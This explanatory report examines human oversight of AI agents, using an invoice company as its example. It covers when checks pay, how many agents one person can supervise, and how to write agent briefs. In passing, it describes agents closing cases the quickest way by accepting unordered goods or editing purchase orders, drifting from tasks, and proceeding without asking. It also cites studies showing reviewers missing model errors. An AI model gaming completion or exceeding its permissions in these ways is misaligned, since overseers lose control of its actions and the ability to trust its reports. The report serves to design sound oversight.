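Factories used a simpler version of this rule long before AI agents. In 1986, the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed that a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of bad parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one divided by the cost of accepting a bad one, and otherwise inspect none, according to Michel Baudin's blog (2017). His rule is simpler because it assumes a perfect inspector, who catches every bad part and raises no false alarms. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists four conditions for the rule. One is that a test of the finished product will catch any bad part before it leaves the factory, so a missed part costs only a repair. The invoice company has no such test once the bank has moved the money, so L is the whole loss.

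Suppose an agent matches invoices to purchase orders, with f set to zero. It gets 2 per cent of matches wrong, and each wrong match costs $150. A clerk who spends $2 worth of time checking each match catches 60 per cent of the errors. Each check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $150, or $1.80, so checking all 2,000 invoices would lose the company $400 a month. Handing the matching back to a clerk would be worse if it took $4 worth of time per invoice, even if the clerk made no mistakes, because the agent's errors cost an average of only $3 per invoice.

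Checking some invoices can be worthwhile even when checking all of them is not. At these rates, a check pays on any invoice where an error would cost more than about $167. Suppose errors on 200 of the 2,000 invoices would cost $800 each and errors on the rest only about $78, which keeps the average at $150. Checking just those 200 returns $9.60 for every $2 spent, a net saving of $1,520 a month.

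Checking changes to a supplier's bank details gives a very different result. Suppose the agent accepts a wrong or fraudulent change 0.5 per cent of the time, the loss is $30,000, and a $10 check catches 60 per cent of the bad changes. The check prevents an average loss of 0.005 × 0.6 × $30,000, or $90, per change, so it is clearly worth the cost. It would still be worthwhile if the checker wrongly held up one good change in ten and each delay cost $50, which would add about $5 per check.

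Now suppose the catch rate is only 13.6 per cent, a figure from research on how people approve agents' actions. The check saves about $20 per change and costs $10, so under the rule the company should keep it. But about $130 of the original $150 expected loss per change remains. The rule only compares a check with no check, so a poor check can pass and still leave the company nearly as exposed as before.

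The company should improve the check itself. Someone could phone the supplier on the number already in the records and ask whether it has changed banks. If the call takes $25 worth of time and catches 90 per cent of bad changes, the remaining loss is $15, and the total cost per change falls from about $140 to $40.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a criterion for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit of right ones, and the probability of a failure. An agent's accuracy score is not enough to make the choice, since it leaves out the person's misses and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

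### Where the rule misleads

The formula treats d as a fixed property of the checker, but people often miss the same errors as the agent, especially when both look at the same evidence. If a forged letter fools the records agent because the letterhead is right, a manager looking at that letterhead will probably pass it too. A catch rate measured on ordinary typing errors is a poor predictor of how many forgeries a checker will catch. The phone call works better because the supplier's answer doesn't depend on the letter.

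Seeing the AI's answer can make this worse. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 difficult items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Without help, panels of three were right on 36.7 per cent of the items that the Sonnet model got wrong. When the raters first saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short reason, this fell to 20.6 per cent. Their accuracy on the items that the model got right rose by 7.3 points, so their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers had become much worse at catching the model's mistakes.

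The raters were recruited from an online panel, and the comparison doesn't prove that the assistance caused the fall. Shi and colleagues also chose items that models found hard, so their figures don't transfer directly to an agent that is right 98 per cent of the time. A second assistance method, which divided the task into parts, showed a similar drop, from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent on a Gemini model's errors. Anyone measuring d should therefore test reviewers on the screen they will actually use.

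Using a second AI model as the checker costs little, but two models tend to share more errors with each other than with people. In the same research, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a model and the human panels. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that if many agents depend on a few underlying models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them at once.

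The error rate p is often unknown, particularly for rare and expensive mistakes. If the agent accepts one bad bank change in 200, the company has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no errors in its first 200 changes. Even after 200 changes without an error, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent, which would triple the expected loss. Asking the agent how sure it is doesn't solve this problem. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini reported similar confidence in its right and wrong answers, and that on the deception tasks its confidence distinguished them no better than chance.

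The rule also gives the error rate above which a check is worthwhile. For bank details, that threshold is about one in 1,800 if the check catches 60 per cent of errors. Few managers could show that an agent errs less often than that, so they should check without waiting for a precise estimate. For matching, the threshold is 2.2 per cent, too close to the assumed 2 per cent for a modest sample to show whether a check is worthwhile, but a wrong guess there costs only a few hundred dollars a month. Fraudsters make both error rates harder to estimate, because they look for whatever the agent gets wrong and send more of it.

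Losses that fall on other people are the easiest to leave out. If the matching agent underpays a small supplier by $150 and the supplier never notices, the company gains $150, so L is negative in its own accounts. The supplier also bears most of R when a checker wrongly holds up a payment. L and R should include everyone's losses, but a company under pressure to cut costs has little reason to do so. This is a good argument for what Tomašev and colleagues call *safety floors*, verification that nobody can skip to save time or money, required for certain kinds of work such as financial transactions and health data.

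### Whether adding a person helps

This assumes that people catch some errors without spoiling too much good work. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for evidence in 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They pooled 370 results using Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that tests with different units can be combined.

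On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Where people were stronger than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Combining them led to losses on choices between fixed options and a gain on creative tasks, though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Results varied greatly between experiments, so these averages predict little about any one workplace.

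Two of their examples, which have the same design, show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI's help 69 per cent. In classifying images of birds, the AI scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

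The hotel result is an example of a large f. The people's final answers were four points worse than the AI's, so if they corrected a third of its errors, they must have made more than one in six of its right answers wrong. Setting f to zero, as in the invoice examples, is safe only when false stops are rare or do little harm.

Most of these experiments used classifiers that predate today's leading language models, so their effect sizes may not describe work with current systems, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions. The overall pattern has held up with newer AI, though. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because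 few researchers had tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the human audits of their work were small.

Tests of single, more recent models mostly agree. Xu and colleagues gave 1,886 items to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people. On the items used to test combinations, the model scored 68.9 per cent, the people 49.9 per cent, and the best combination of the two 69.3 per cent. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items. The people had no special expertise, and the study was too small to tell a gain of 0.4 points from chance.

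Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement because people and Sonnet were about equally accurate and often failed on different items. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent, against 65.3 per cent for the model alone, but nobody knows that in advance. Across 260 ways of choosing between the two answers, even the best rules averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the two was more accurate alone.

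Experts don't necessarily do better with AI either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

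The clearest recent exception comes from stock control. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an ordering algorithm made a recommendation, a language model adjusted it, and a person made the final choice. Averaged over three test cases, this team beat both the model and the people working from the algorithm alone, and did about 10 per cent better than the stronger of the two. Three cases are few, but the result shows that combining people and AI doesn't always make performance worse.

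These averages don't show that the bank check is a mistake. Accuracy scores usually give every error the same weight, but a missed fraud costs the company $30,000, while a needless phone call takes a few minutes. A checker who is less accurate than the agent overall can still be worth having if they catch some of the expensive errors. The evidence does count against asking a person for a second opinion on routine decisions where the agent is better and both kinds of error do about the same harm.

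The evidence also favours giving people a separate part of the work. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different subtasks, though they warn that something else about those experiments may explain the difference. This arrangement has been studied much less than having people review an AI's answer. In the 2024 analysis, more than 95 per cent of the systems had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance.

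### The invoice steps, sorted

With the figures above, the manager might assign the steps like this.

| Step | What decides it | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Software can check the totals | Agent alone |
| Match it to the order, when an error would cost under $167 | A check costs more than it saves | Agent alone |
| Match it to the order, when an error would cost more | A check pays | Agent, with a clerk checking |
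| Query a mismatch by email | Irreversible, but a poor email about 20 boxes costs little | Agent alone, within limits on what it may offer |
| Correct a postal address | Cheap to reverse | Agent alone |
| Change bank details | A large loss that nobody can undo | Agent prepares the change, and a person phones the supplier first |
| Change a phone number | The company relies on it to confirm bank changes | Agent prepares the change, and a person calls the old number |
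| Judge whether a new supplier is sound | Unrecorded context and personal judgement | Person, using documents the agent collects |

A wrong phone number can lead to a surprisingly large loss, even though anyone can correct it in a minute. If the company confirms bank changes by calling the number on file, a fraudster can send a new phone number in March and a new bank account in April, and when the manager calls to check, the fraudster will answer. In the paper order, the records agent entered a new phone number from a supplier's email without asking anyone. The loss from a wrong entry includes any losses in later steps that rely on it, so a phone number that protects $30,000 needs nearly as much care as the bank account.

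## The human orchestrator's job and how many agents one person can direct

People keep a few of the invoice steps, such as phoning a supplier about a new bank account. Somebody also has to direct the agents that do the rest, though no list of steps includes that job. How well the accounts manager does it depends on the powers and information the company gives them, and on how often the agents need their attention.

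### Six duties

The human orchestrator first sets the goal and the priorities within it. This requires the authority to settle trade-offs, such as whether to keep cash in the bank or pay early for a discount, and enough knowledge of the business to recognize them. It takes little time but has to happen before the agents start. If the manager only tells the agents to clear the day's invoices, the quickest way to close the paper case is to accept 20 boxes that nobody ordered.

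To divide the work, the orchestrator has to know which parts depend on each other. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in their own research organisation at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eleven split the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One who misjudged the split found that reconciling the overlapping results took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. At the invoice company, two agents editing the same supplier's record could cause the same problem.

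To grant and limit permissions, the orchestrator needs control over the agents' accounts, which in many companies belongs to the IT department. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists what a person overseeing an agent must be able to do: inspect the evidence, reject or change a plan, pause the work, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state. The orchestrator also has to know what each permission allows, since an agent with full access to a mailbox can answer a complaint as well as read it. If a manager notices at six in the evening that the email agent is arguing with suppliers but can't revoke its access to the mailbox, they can only write to IT, where everyone may have left for the day.

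Escalations arrive while the agents work, so the orchestrator needs free time to answer them. The orchestrator also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists an "independent basis for judgment" and the power to stop the action among the conditions of real oversight, and argues that a person who sees the wrong evidence or arrives too late has no meaningful control. The phone call that confirms a bank change gives the manager that basis.

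A field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba suggests that late answers can hurt customer service. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, followed 647 customer service workers for 17 days in August 2024. The company had randomly chosen 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that handled standard questions while they kept answering the harder ones themselves. Chats became shorter, but customers gave much lower ratings to chats in the category the agent handled. Workers kept up the quality of service when monitoring software passed them a chat because the agent could not solve the problem. But when the software passed on a chat because the customer was already annoyed, they wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution, and the rating suffered.

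Workers who took over on their own initiative, before annoyance set in, limited the damage. However, the experiment randomised who supervised an agent, not when they stepped in, so those chats may have been easier to rescue for other reasons.

To decide when work is done, the orchestrator has to know how the work could be wrong without looking wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained defects that caused no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Similarly, an empty invoice queue shows that the agents have stopped, but it is little evidence that they paid the right amounts.

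The last duty, answering for the result, depends on the other five and on a record of what each agent did and who approved it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that where agents delegate to other agents, whoever operates the orchestrating layer should oversee the whole chain. The accounts manager is therefore still responsible for a payment even if the orchestrator agent gave the instruction. But a manager who answers for payments without the power to limit, question or stop them is in the position that Elish called a moral crumple zone.

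### Manager, product owner, air traffic controller

The familiar job closest to the orchestrator's is a line manager's. Both assign work, set limits, take questions and answer for what others did. They differ in how they find out whether an instruction has been understood. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that theories of delegation assume a subordinate whose understanding the manager can check in conversation. Staff also learn the reasons behind an instruction from years of working together, but the orchestrator has to write those reasons down for an agent.

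Tomašev and colleagues borrow the aviation term *authority gradient* for a gap in rank or experience so wide that it stops people communicating properly, as when a junior pilot says nothing about a captain's mistake. They suggest that agents may also be reluctant to challenge a request, because they tend to try to please people and follow instructions. An agent's failure to object to a plan is therefore weaker evidence that the plan is sound than an experienced clerk's would be.

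In the Scrum method of software development, a *product owner* decides what a team should build and in what order. An orchestrator sets goals and priorities for agents in much the same way. But a product owner leaves the decision of how to build it to a team of professionals, who bring their own standards and can tell a colleague that an idea is dangerous. The orchestrator has to supply those standards and also decide which systems the agents can reach.

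Like the orchestrator, an air traffic controller divides limited attention among many things that move at once. But a radar screen shows where each aircraft is, and the required distance between two of them is a number. Nothing on the accounts manager's screen shows that a polite email has offended a supplier. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* makes the same objection to Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which assumes physical systems whose state can be measured against a clear truth. Each aircraft also has a pilot who can refuse an unsafe instruction. However, most agents can stop and wait for an answer, which an aircraft can't do in mid-air.

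### Directing agents as new work

Software developers are the best-studied group whose jobs have moved towards directing agents. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) invited 4,000 Microsoft developers to take a survey in August 2026, and analysed 331 of the 355 responses. They asked an open-ended question about what developers could now do at work because of AI that they couldn't do before. Three AI models proposed themes, two researchers checked these against the answers, and the models then sorted the answers by theme. One researcher sorted 50 of the answers again without seeing the models' choices, and the results closely matched.

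Most answers described doing familiar work faster (45 per cent) or doing work that had been out of reach (36.9 per cent). Another 12.4 per cent described a new kind of work that exists because of AI. These included 6.3 per cent of all respondents, or about 21 people, who wrote about directing and supervising agents, and 2.7 per cent, or about nine, who wrote about setting the standard that an agent's work has to meet. One of them complained that "right now AI sort of just stops", leaving the developer to work out whether the job was finished. Another expected engineering to become mostly refining the criteria for success.

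These percentages don't measure how common the work is. A developer who directs agents all day but doesn't think of it as a new ability would have answered differently or not at all, and people who answer a survey about AI may care more about it than their colleagues. The survey does show that some developers already have the job and treat deciding when an agent has finished as a task in itself. Choudhuri and colleagues warn of the *hollow orchestrator*, who keeps the role but can no longer follow the work they approve. The idea comes from their earlier research, and this survey did not measure how many developers fit it.

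Anthropic's *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report* (2026) claims that the software engineer's role is changing "from implementer to orchestrator" and now consists mainly of directing and evaluating agents. Anthropic sells coding agents, and it supports the claim with customer success stories and research on its own staff. Its own figures are more modest. Developers used AI in about 60 per cent of their work but said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 per cent of their tasks. Anthropic adds that this is changing quickly, so the second figure may already be too low. Even so, the figures describe developers who worked alongside an agent most of the time, which left them much less room to direct a large team of agents.

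### Span of control and fan-out

A manager's *span of control* is the number of people they can manage effectively. Organisational research has found no single best number. In Tomašev and colleagues' summary, it depends on the goal, the field, the complexity of the work and how much reliability matters compared with cost. They leave open how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that agents already act too fast and too often for the person who is legally responsible, which strains accountability even when one person oversees one agent. It also argues that adding agents to watch the others does not remove the problem, because the watchers carry the same risks and can notice trouble without preventing it.

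Robotics researchers have a more exact tool. *Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. In 2004 Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed the equation

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot keeps making useful progress after an instruction, and interaction time is how long a person must spend on it before it can continue. A car moves only while its driver is steering, so the two times are nearly equal and one person can drive only one car. A factory robot that runs for months after a day of setup has a very high fan-out, meaning one person can direct many of them.

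Olsen and Wood tested the equation with races in which students steered up to 18 simulated robots through mazes to find targets, for cash prizes. Robots that stopped at the first obstacle gave an average fan-out of 1.46, those that bounced off obstacles 2.94, and those that planned a route 5.11. Fan-out for the planning robots rose to 9.09 in mazes with fewer obstacles, and fell to 3.97 in the original mazes when a smaller screen forced people to scroll. Fan-out therefore depends on the difficulty of the task and the size of the screen as well as the agent's skill.

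Interaction time grows as a person takes on more agents, so better agents would not raise the limit in simple proportion, although the equation suggests they would. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, remembering what that one was doing, solving its problem, and giving it the command. The first two get longer with every robot added. They also expected a *fan-out plateau*, a number beyond which extra robots would add nothing and might make things worse by taking up attention. Finding it directly would have taken too many trials, so they estimated fan-out from the average number of robots active at once. Their robots never crashed, so people probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones.

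Later work has mostly lowered the estimates. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator believes it can. In their experiment, two widely used models overestimated fan-out, and the more people misjudged the robot's ability, the further they fell below the maximum possible fan-out. For example, a manager who checks every ten minutes on an agent that could safely run for an hour will direct far fewer agents than its ability allows. A manager who overestimates an agent will leave it running long after it has gone wrong.

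### When requests have to wait

The fan-out equation gives an upper limit but doesn't show how long agents wait for answers as a person approaches it. Suppose each agent raises three requests an hour, and the orchestrator takes an average of four minutes to answer one. That person can answer 15 requests an hour. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling agents, models escalations as a queue with a standard formula, which for a single person becomes

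average wait = load ÷ (requests answered per hour at full speed − requests arriving per hour)

Load is the share of the person's time that requests take up. Three agents send nine requests an hour, so the load is 9 ÷ 15, or 60 per cent, and the average wait is 0.6 ÷ 6 hours, or six minutes. With four agents the load rises to 80 per cent and the wait to 16 minutes. Five agents would fill the whole hour, and because requests come at irregular intervals, the queue would grow without limit.

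This calculation assumes that agents carry on with other work while they wait, and so keep sending requests at the same rate. Many agents instead stop until they get an answer. A stopped agent sends no requests, so the queue can't grow indefinitely, and the overload leaves agents idle instead. The last column of the table shows the result if each agent works for an average of 20 minutes between requests and then stops to wait for an answer.

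| Agents | Load if agents keep working | Average wait if agents keep working | Average number at work if agents stop to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 6 minutes | 2.4 |
| 4 | 80% | 16 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 | 100% | Grows without limit | 3.6 |
| 10 | 200% | Grows without limit | 4.9 |

Doubling the number of agents from five to ten adds only 1.3 working agents, and about half of the ten are idle at any moment. The average number working can never exceed five, however many agents the company buys. This is the same limit the fan-out equation gives (20 minutes ÷ 4 minutes). The orchestrator may not notice the overload, because every request eventually gets answered.

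The arithmetic also assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and that answering times vary widely around four minutes, with many short ones and a few long. It assumes that one person answers in order of arrival, does nothing else, and never gets slower or more careless. Some of these assumptions are pessimistic. If every answer took exactly four minutes, for example, the waits would halve. But most are optimistic. If the orchestrator needs one extra minute per request to remember what the agent was doing, three agents produce a 75 per cent load and a 15-minute wait, and a fourth raises the load to 100 per cent.

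Tired people may also answer more slowly or less accurately as the queue gets longer, an effect that *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) acknowledges its queueing model leaves out. Poor answers then produce more requests. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts all the human attention a task uses, including review and the repair of mistakes that review missed. AI relieves an overloaded team only if that total is less than the time people would need to do the task themselves, so even an agent that drafts in seconds may not help.

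Because waits rise so steeply near full load, *SARC* argues that a company has to decide at the same time what agents must ask about and how many people will answer. A manager who adds "ask me before emailing any new supplier" to the brief is also making a staffing decision. If there aren't enough people to answer, *SARC* says the company should add some, change the rule or block the action rather than let it go ahead without an answer. Simulations of robot operators by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggest leaving some time unfilled, since operators appeared to be more effective when they worked below their maximum capacity.

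A person's workload depends more on how many requests the agents send than on how many agents there are. If one in ten of the invoice company's 95 daily invoices raises a question, the questions take the manager 38 minutes a day, whether two or twenty agents do the work. Together with the reserved decisions, that is less than an hour and a half. But if the agents process the whole batch between nine and ten in the morning, the questions take up 63 per cent of the manager's time in that hour, about the same load as for someone supervising three agents in the example. Spreading the batch over the day would lower this peak with no drawback.

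### How many agents people supervise now

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users. Eight usually ran three coding sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one person who could delegate small, isolated problems to 20 cloud sessions. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring took extra effort. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate answer, and sometimes found an agent still waiting on a question they had never seen.

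Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, logs each session and shows which agent needs attention. They tested it on 16 developers, who each worked on two small software projects for 20 minutes apiece, one with the tool and one without. The tool raised the average peak number of agents running at once from 2.31 to 3.25, and the average number of tasks completed from 4.19 to 5.69 out of six. It did not significantly improve people's sense of control or their success in redirecting an agent. The developers did not have to review or merge the code, and in a real job that work could have taken up much of the time they saved. Most were also fairly new to running agents in parallel.

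These numbers are close to the three or four agents in the worked example, but partly by luck, since the example's four minutes and three requests are invented. The numbers also come from programmers with small tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) has the same limitation. Its 17 developers, 12 of them at one company, had tasks short enough that they could skip live monitoring and review the result afterwards. The research covered here includes no comparable count for accounts departments or hospitals, so a company should measure its own requests per hour and minutes per answer.

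Changing the agent can also change how much work a person must review, even when accuracy stays almost the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work but only 29.6 per cent of the other's. The first system needs about a third more reviewing, so an orchestrator who could keep up with the second might fall behind with the first.

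### One person or several

A company could give the whole role to one person, or divide it between a goal-setter, a supervisor who answers the agents, and a reviewer who judges the results. The strongest case is for a separate reviewer. Someone who wrote the instructions tends to see what they intended in the output, and someone who has spent the morning unblocking an agent wants the job to be finished. For similar reasons, accountants have long had one person prepare a payment and another release it.

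Supervisors can also reduce waiting by sharing a queue. If two people supervise eight of the agents in the example, under the same assumptions, and each takes four, a request waits 16 minutes on average. If both answer from one shared queue, the average wait falls to about seven minutes, because no request waits for one person while the other is free. The wait is no shorter if only one of them knows enough to answer.

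It is less clear whether supervisors should specialise. Whetten and colleagues found that specialisation correlated with performance when several people controlled robots together. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), a later experiment with 28 people and eight real robots, concluded that strict specialisation might not be best, because some overlap in responsibilities gave teams flexibility and seemed to increase trust between operators.

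Wang and colleagues think that specialised, full-time supervisors might have served the agent's customers better, but that the work could exhaust them emotionally and erode their skills. They did not test that arrangement. The workers they studied supervised the agent alongside their own chats and gave more attention to the chats they handled themselves. Overall service became faster, with no material change in quality.

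When the orchestrator's role is divided, each person may assume another is responsible. If the person who sets the goal never hears the agents' questions, they won't learn that the goal was unclear, and a reviewer who can't stop the work can only object to it. One named person should be responsible for the result and have the authority to overrule the others. At low volumes, the same person can set the goal and answer the agents' questions, and the first duty to hand over is reviewing the work where a mistake would do the most harm.

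At the invoice company, the accounts manager therefore sets the goal, writes the brief and answers the agents' questions, while a clerk phones suppliers about bank changes and a second person releases the payments. The manager also needs a deputy who has the same access and knows the brief equally well. Otherwise the agents would have nobody to ask if the manager were ill for a week.

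## Writing the brief and settling what it leaves open

Agents lack the background that long-serving staff have, so the accounts manager has to put it in the brief. Because no brief covers every case, the manager must also decide in advance what the agents should do when they reach one it leaves out.

### What a brief contains

| Part | What the manager writes | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
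| Goal and reason | The result, and why the company wants it | The agent closes cases the quickest way, for example by accepting goods nobody ordered |
| Inputs | The records to use, and which one counts if they disagree | The agent believes a supplier's email over the purchase order |
| Limits | What the agent must not do, even if it would help | The agent offers a new price to end an argument |
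| Permissions | What the agent can read, change and send | An agent that only needed to read bank details overwrites them |
| Test of completion | The evidence that would show the work is finished | The agent counts a case as closed once it has sent an email |
| When to ask | The situations that need a person | The agent guesses about a bank account, or stops over a $2 rounding difference |
| What to report | Results, open cases and assumptions | The manager can't tell which payments rest on a guess |

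The reason is easy to leave out because the person writing the brief already knows it. It is worth a sentence because it helps the agent with cases the limits don't mention. An agent that knows the company wants to keep its small suppliers has grounds to choose a polite reminder over a stern one, even if the brief doesn't cover tone.

A limit is a written instruction that the agent may or may not follow, whereas a permission is a software setting that holds whatever the agent does. The manager should list the permissions in the brief so that agents don't waste time on things they can't do, but someone also has to set them in the software.

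### One instruction, short and full

Suppose the manager's whole brief is "deal with the mismatched invoices". A full version might be:

- *Goal and reason.* For each invoice in today's mismatch folder, find out why it differs from its purchase order and prepare the correct payment. We pay only for what we ordered and received. We also want to keep our suppliers, so a slow answer is better than a rude one.
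- *Inputs.* Use the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery record and our past emails with the supplier. If they disagree about what we ordered or at what price, go by the purchase order.
- *Limits.* Do not accept extra goods, agree to a new price or change a purchase order. Do not suggest that a supplier has been dishonest. Send one email and one reminder per invoice.
- *Permissions.* You can read all four kinds of record, email suppliers at the address we hold, and correct postal addresses. You can draft changes to phone numbers and bank details, but a clerk will confirm and enter them. You can prepare payments but not release them.
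- *Test of completion.* An invoice is finished when the quantity, price and total agree with the purchase order and the delivery record, to within $5, and the payment is ready. Sending an email does not finish it.
- *When to ask.* Ask me if a supplier disputes our figures, if an invoice looks fraudulent (and do not write to that supplier), if three days pass without a reply, or if one uncertainty affects ten or more invoices. Otherwise choose the option that is easiest to undo and carry on.
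- *What to report.* By four o'clock, list each invoice with the cause of the difference, the amount prepared and anything you assumed.

The bill was for 120 boxes of paper, but the order was for 100. Under the short brief, an agent could accept the 20 extra boxes or edit the purchase order to 120 so that the two records agree. It could also reject the bill, or pay for 100 and tell nobody, leaving the supplier to chase the balance. Each option deals with the invoice and empties the folder, so the folder would look the same to the manager whichever one the agent chose.

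Under the full brief, the agent checks the delivery record, finds that 100 boxes arrived, and asks the supplier about the other 20. The supplier apologises and sends a corrected invoice and a new phone number. The agent prepares a payment for 100 boxes and drafts the phone number change, and a clerk calls the old number before entering the new one. The manager reads in the afternoon's list that the supplier billed 20 boxes by mistake.

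Suppose the delivery record shows 120 boxes, and the supplier replies that somebody at the company phoned to order 20 more. The agent isn't allowed to accept extra goods, and the supplier disputes the company's figures, so the agent asks the manager. The manager may know who made the call and can settle the matter quickly.

Even the full brief has gaps. If a bill includes a $6 delivery charge that the order doesn't mention, the difference is over the $5 tolerance, but nobody is disputing the bill. The agent has to rely on the brief's last line, about asking. It leaves the charge out of the prepared payment and records this as an assumption, because the choice is easy to reverse while nobody has released the money.

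Writing all this might take the manager half an hour, a short time for a brief the agents use every working day. For a one-off ten-minute job, a one-line brief and a quick look at the result would probably take less time.

### How agents lose the intent behind a task

The manager's brief goes to the orchestrator agent, which writes a new and usually shorter brief for each agent below it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how this can go wrong in a system where a lead agent splits a research question among subagents that search at the same time. At first the developers let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The lead agent couldn't steer the subagents once they had started,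 so the mistake lasted until they returned their results.

Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. That list resembles the table above but omits the reason and when to ask. The developers also added rules about effort to the instructions, because early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and three to ten tool calls, while complex research might use more than ten subagents. Limiting the invoice agents to one email and one reminder serves the same purpose.

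In the invoice company, the orchestrator agent might tell the email agent, "Ask the supplier about the 20 extra boxes." That instruction leaves out the reason for the task and the ban on accepting extra goods. If the supplier then offers a discount on the 20 boxes, the email agent has no reason to refuse. Information also goes missing when agents report back. The email agent might report, "Resolved, new phone number attached," and the records agent would not know that the number came from an unverified email.

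Short reports are partly deliberate. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a subagent reads a customer's whole order history and passes on only 50 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), which keeps the main agent's working material focused. The guidance recommends this when most of what the subagent reads is irrelevant to the main task and there are clear criteria for what to extract. Looking up an order meets those conditions, but handling a dispute doesn't, because the manager may care about a detail in the supplier's email that nobody thought to ask for.

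The broadest evidence comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected more than 1,600 annotated records of runs on seven popular multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design (including unclear specifications), misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. Misalignment between agents includes drifting from the task, withholding information another agent needs, ignoring another agent's input, and going ahead without asking for clarification.

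Agents rarely seem to withhold information outright. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same 14 types, puts the prevalence of withholding information at 0.8 per cent, compared with 7.4 per cent for drifting from the task and 6.8 per cent for proceeding despite ambiguity. These figures may repeat the ones from 2025, so they shouldn't count as a second measurement. They suggest that an agent with an unclear instruction more often proceeds than withholds information.

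Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not be enough to solve the problem, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" when their structure is flawed (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). Their argument is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with human organisations. Their records and Anthropic's account both date from 2025, and current models may fail less often or in different ways.

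Using fewer agents avoids some of the loss. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites recent research in which a single agent with the same tools and retrieved material often matched or beat a multi-agent workflow at much lower cost. Anthropic reported that several agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent on its internal research test, but its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. Anthropic also considered multi-agent systems a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other.

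By that standard, it makes sense to split 95 separate invoices among several agents, but not the steps of one disputed invoice. The company could give each mismatch to one agent to handle from the first comparison to the prepared payment. But an agent that reads suppliers' emails would then also need access to more of the company's records, so changes to bank details should still go through somebody else.

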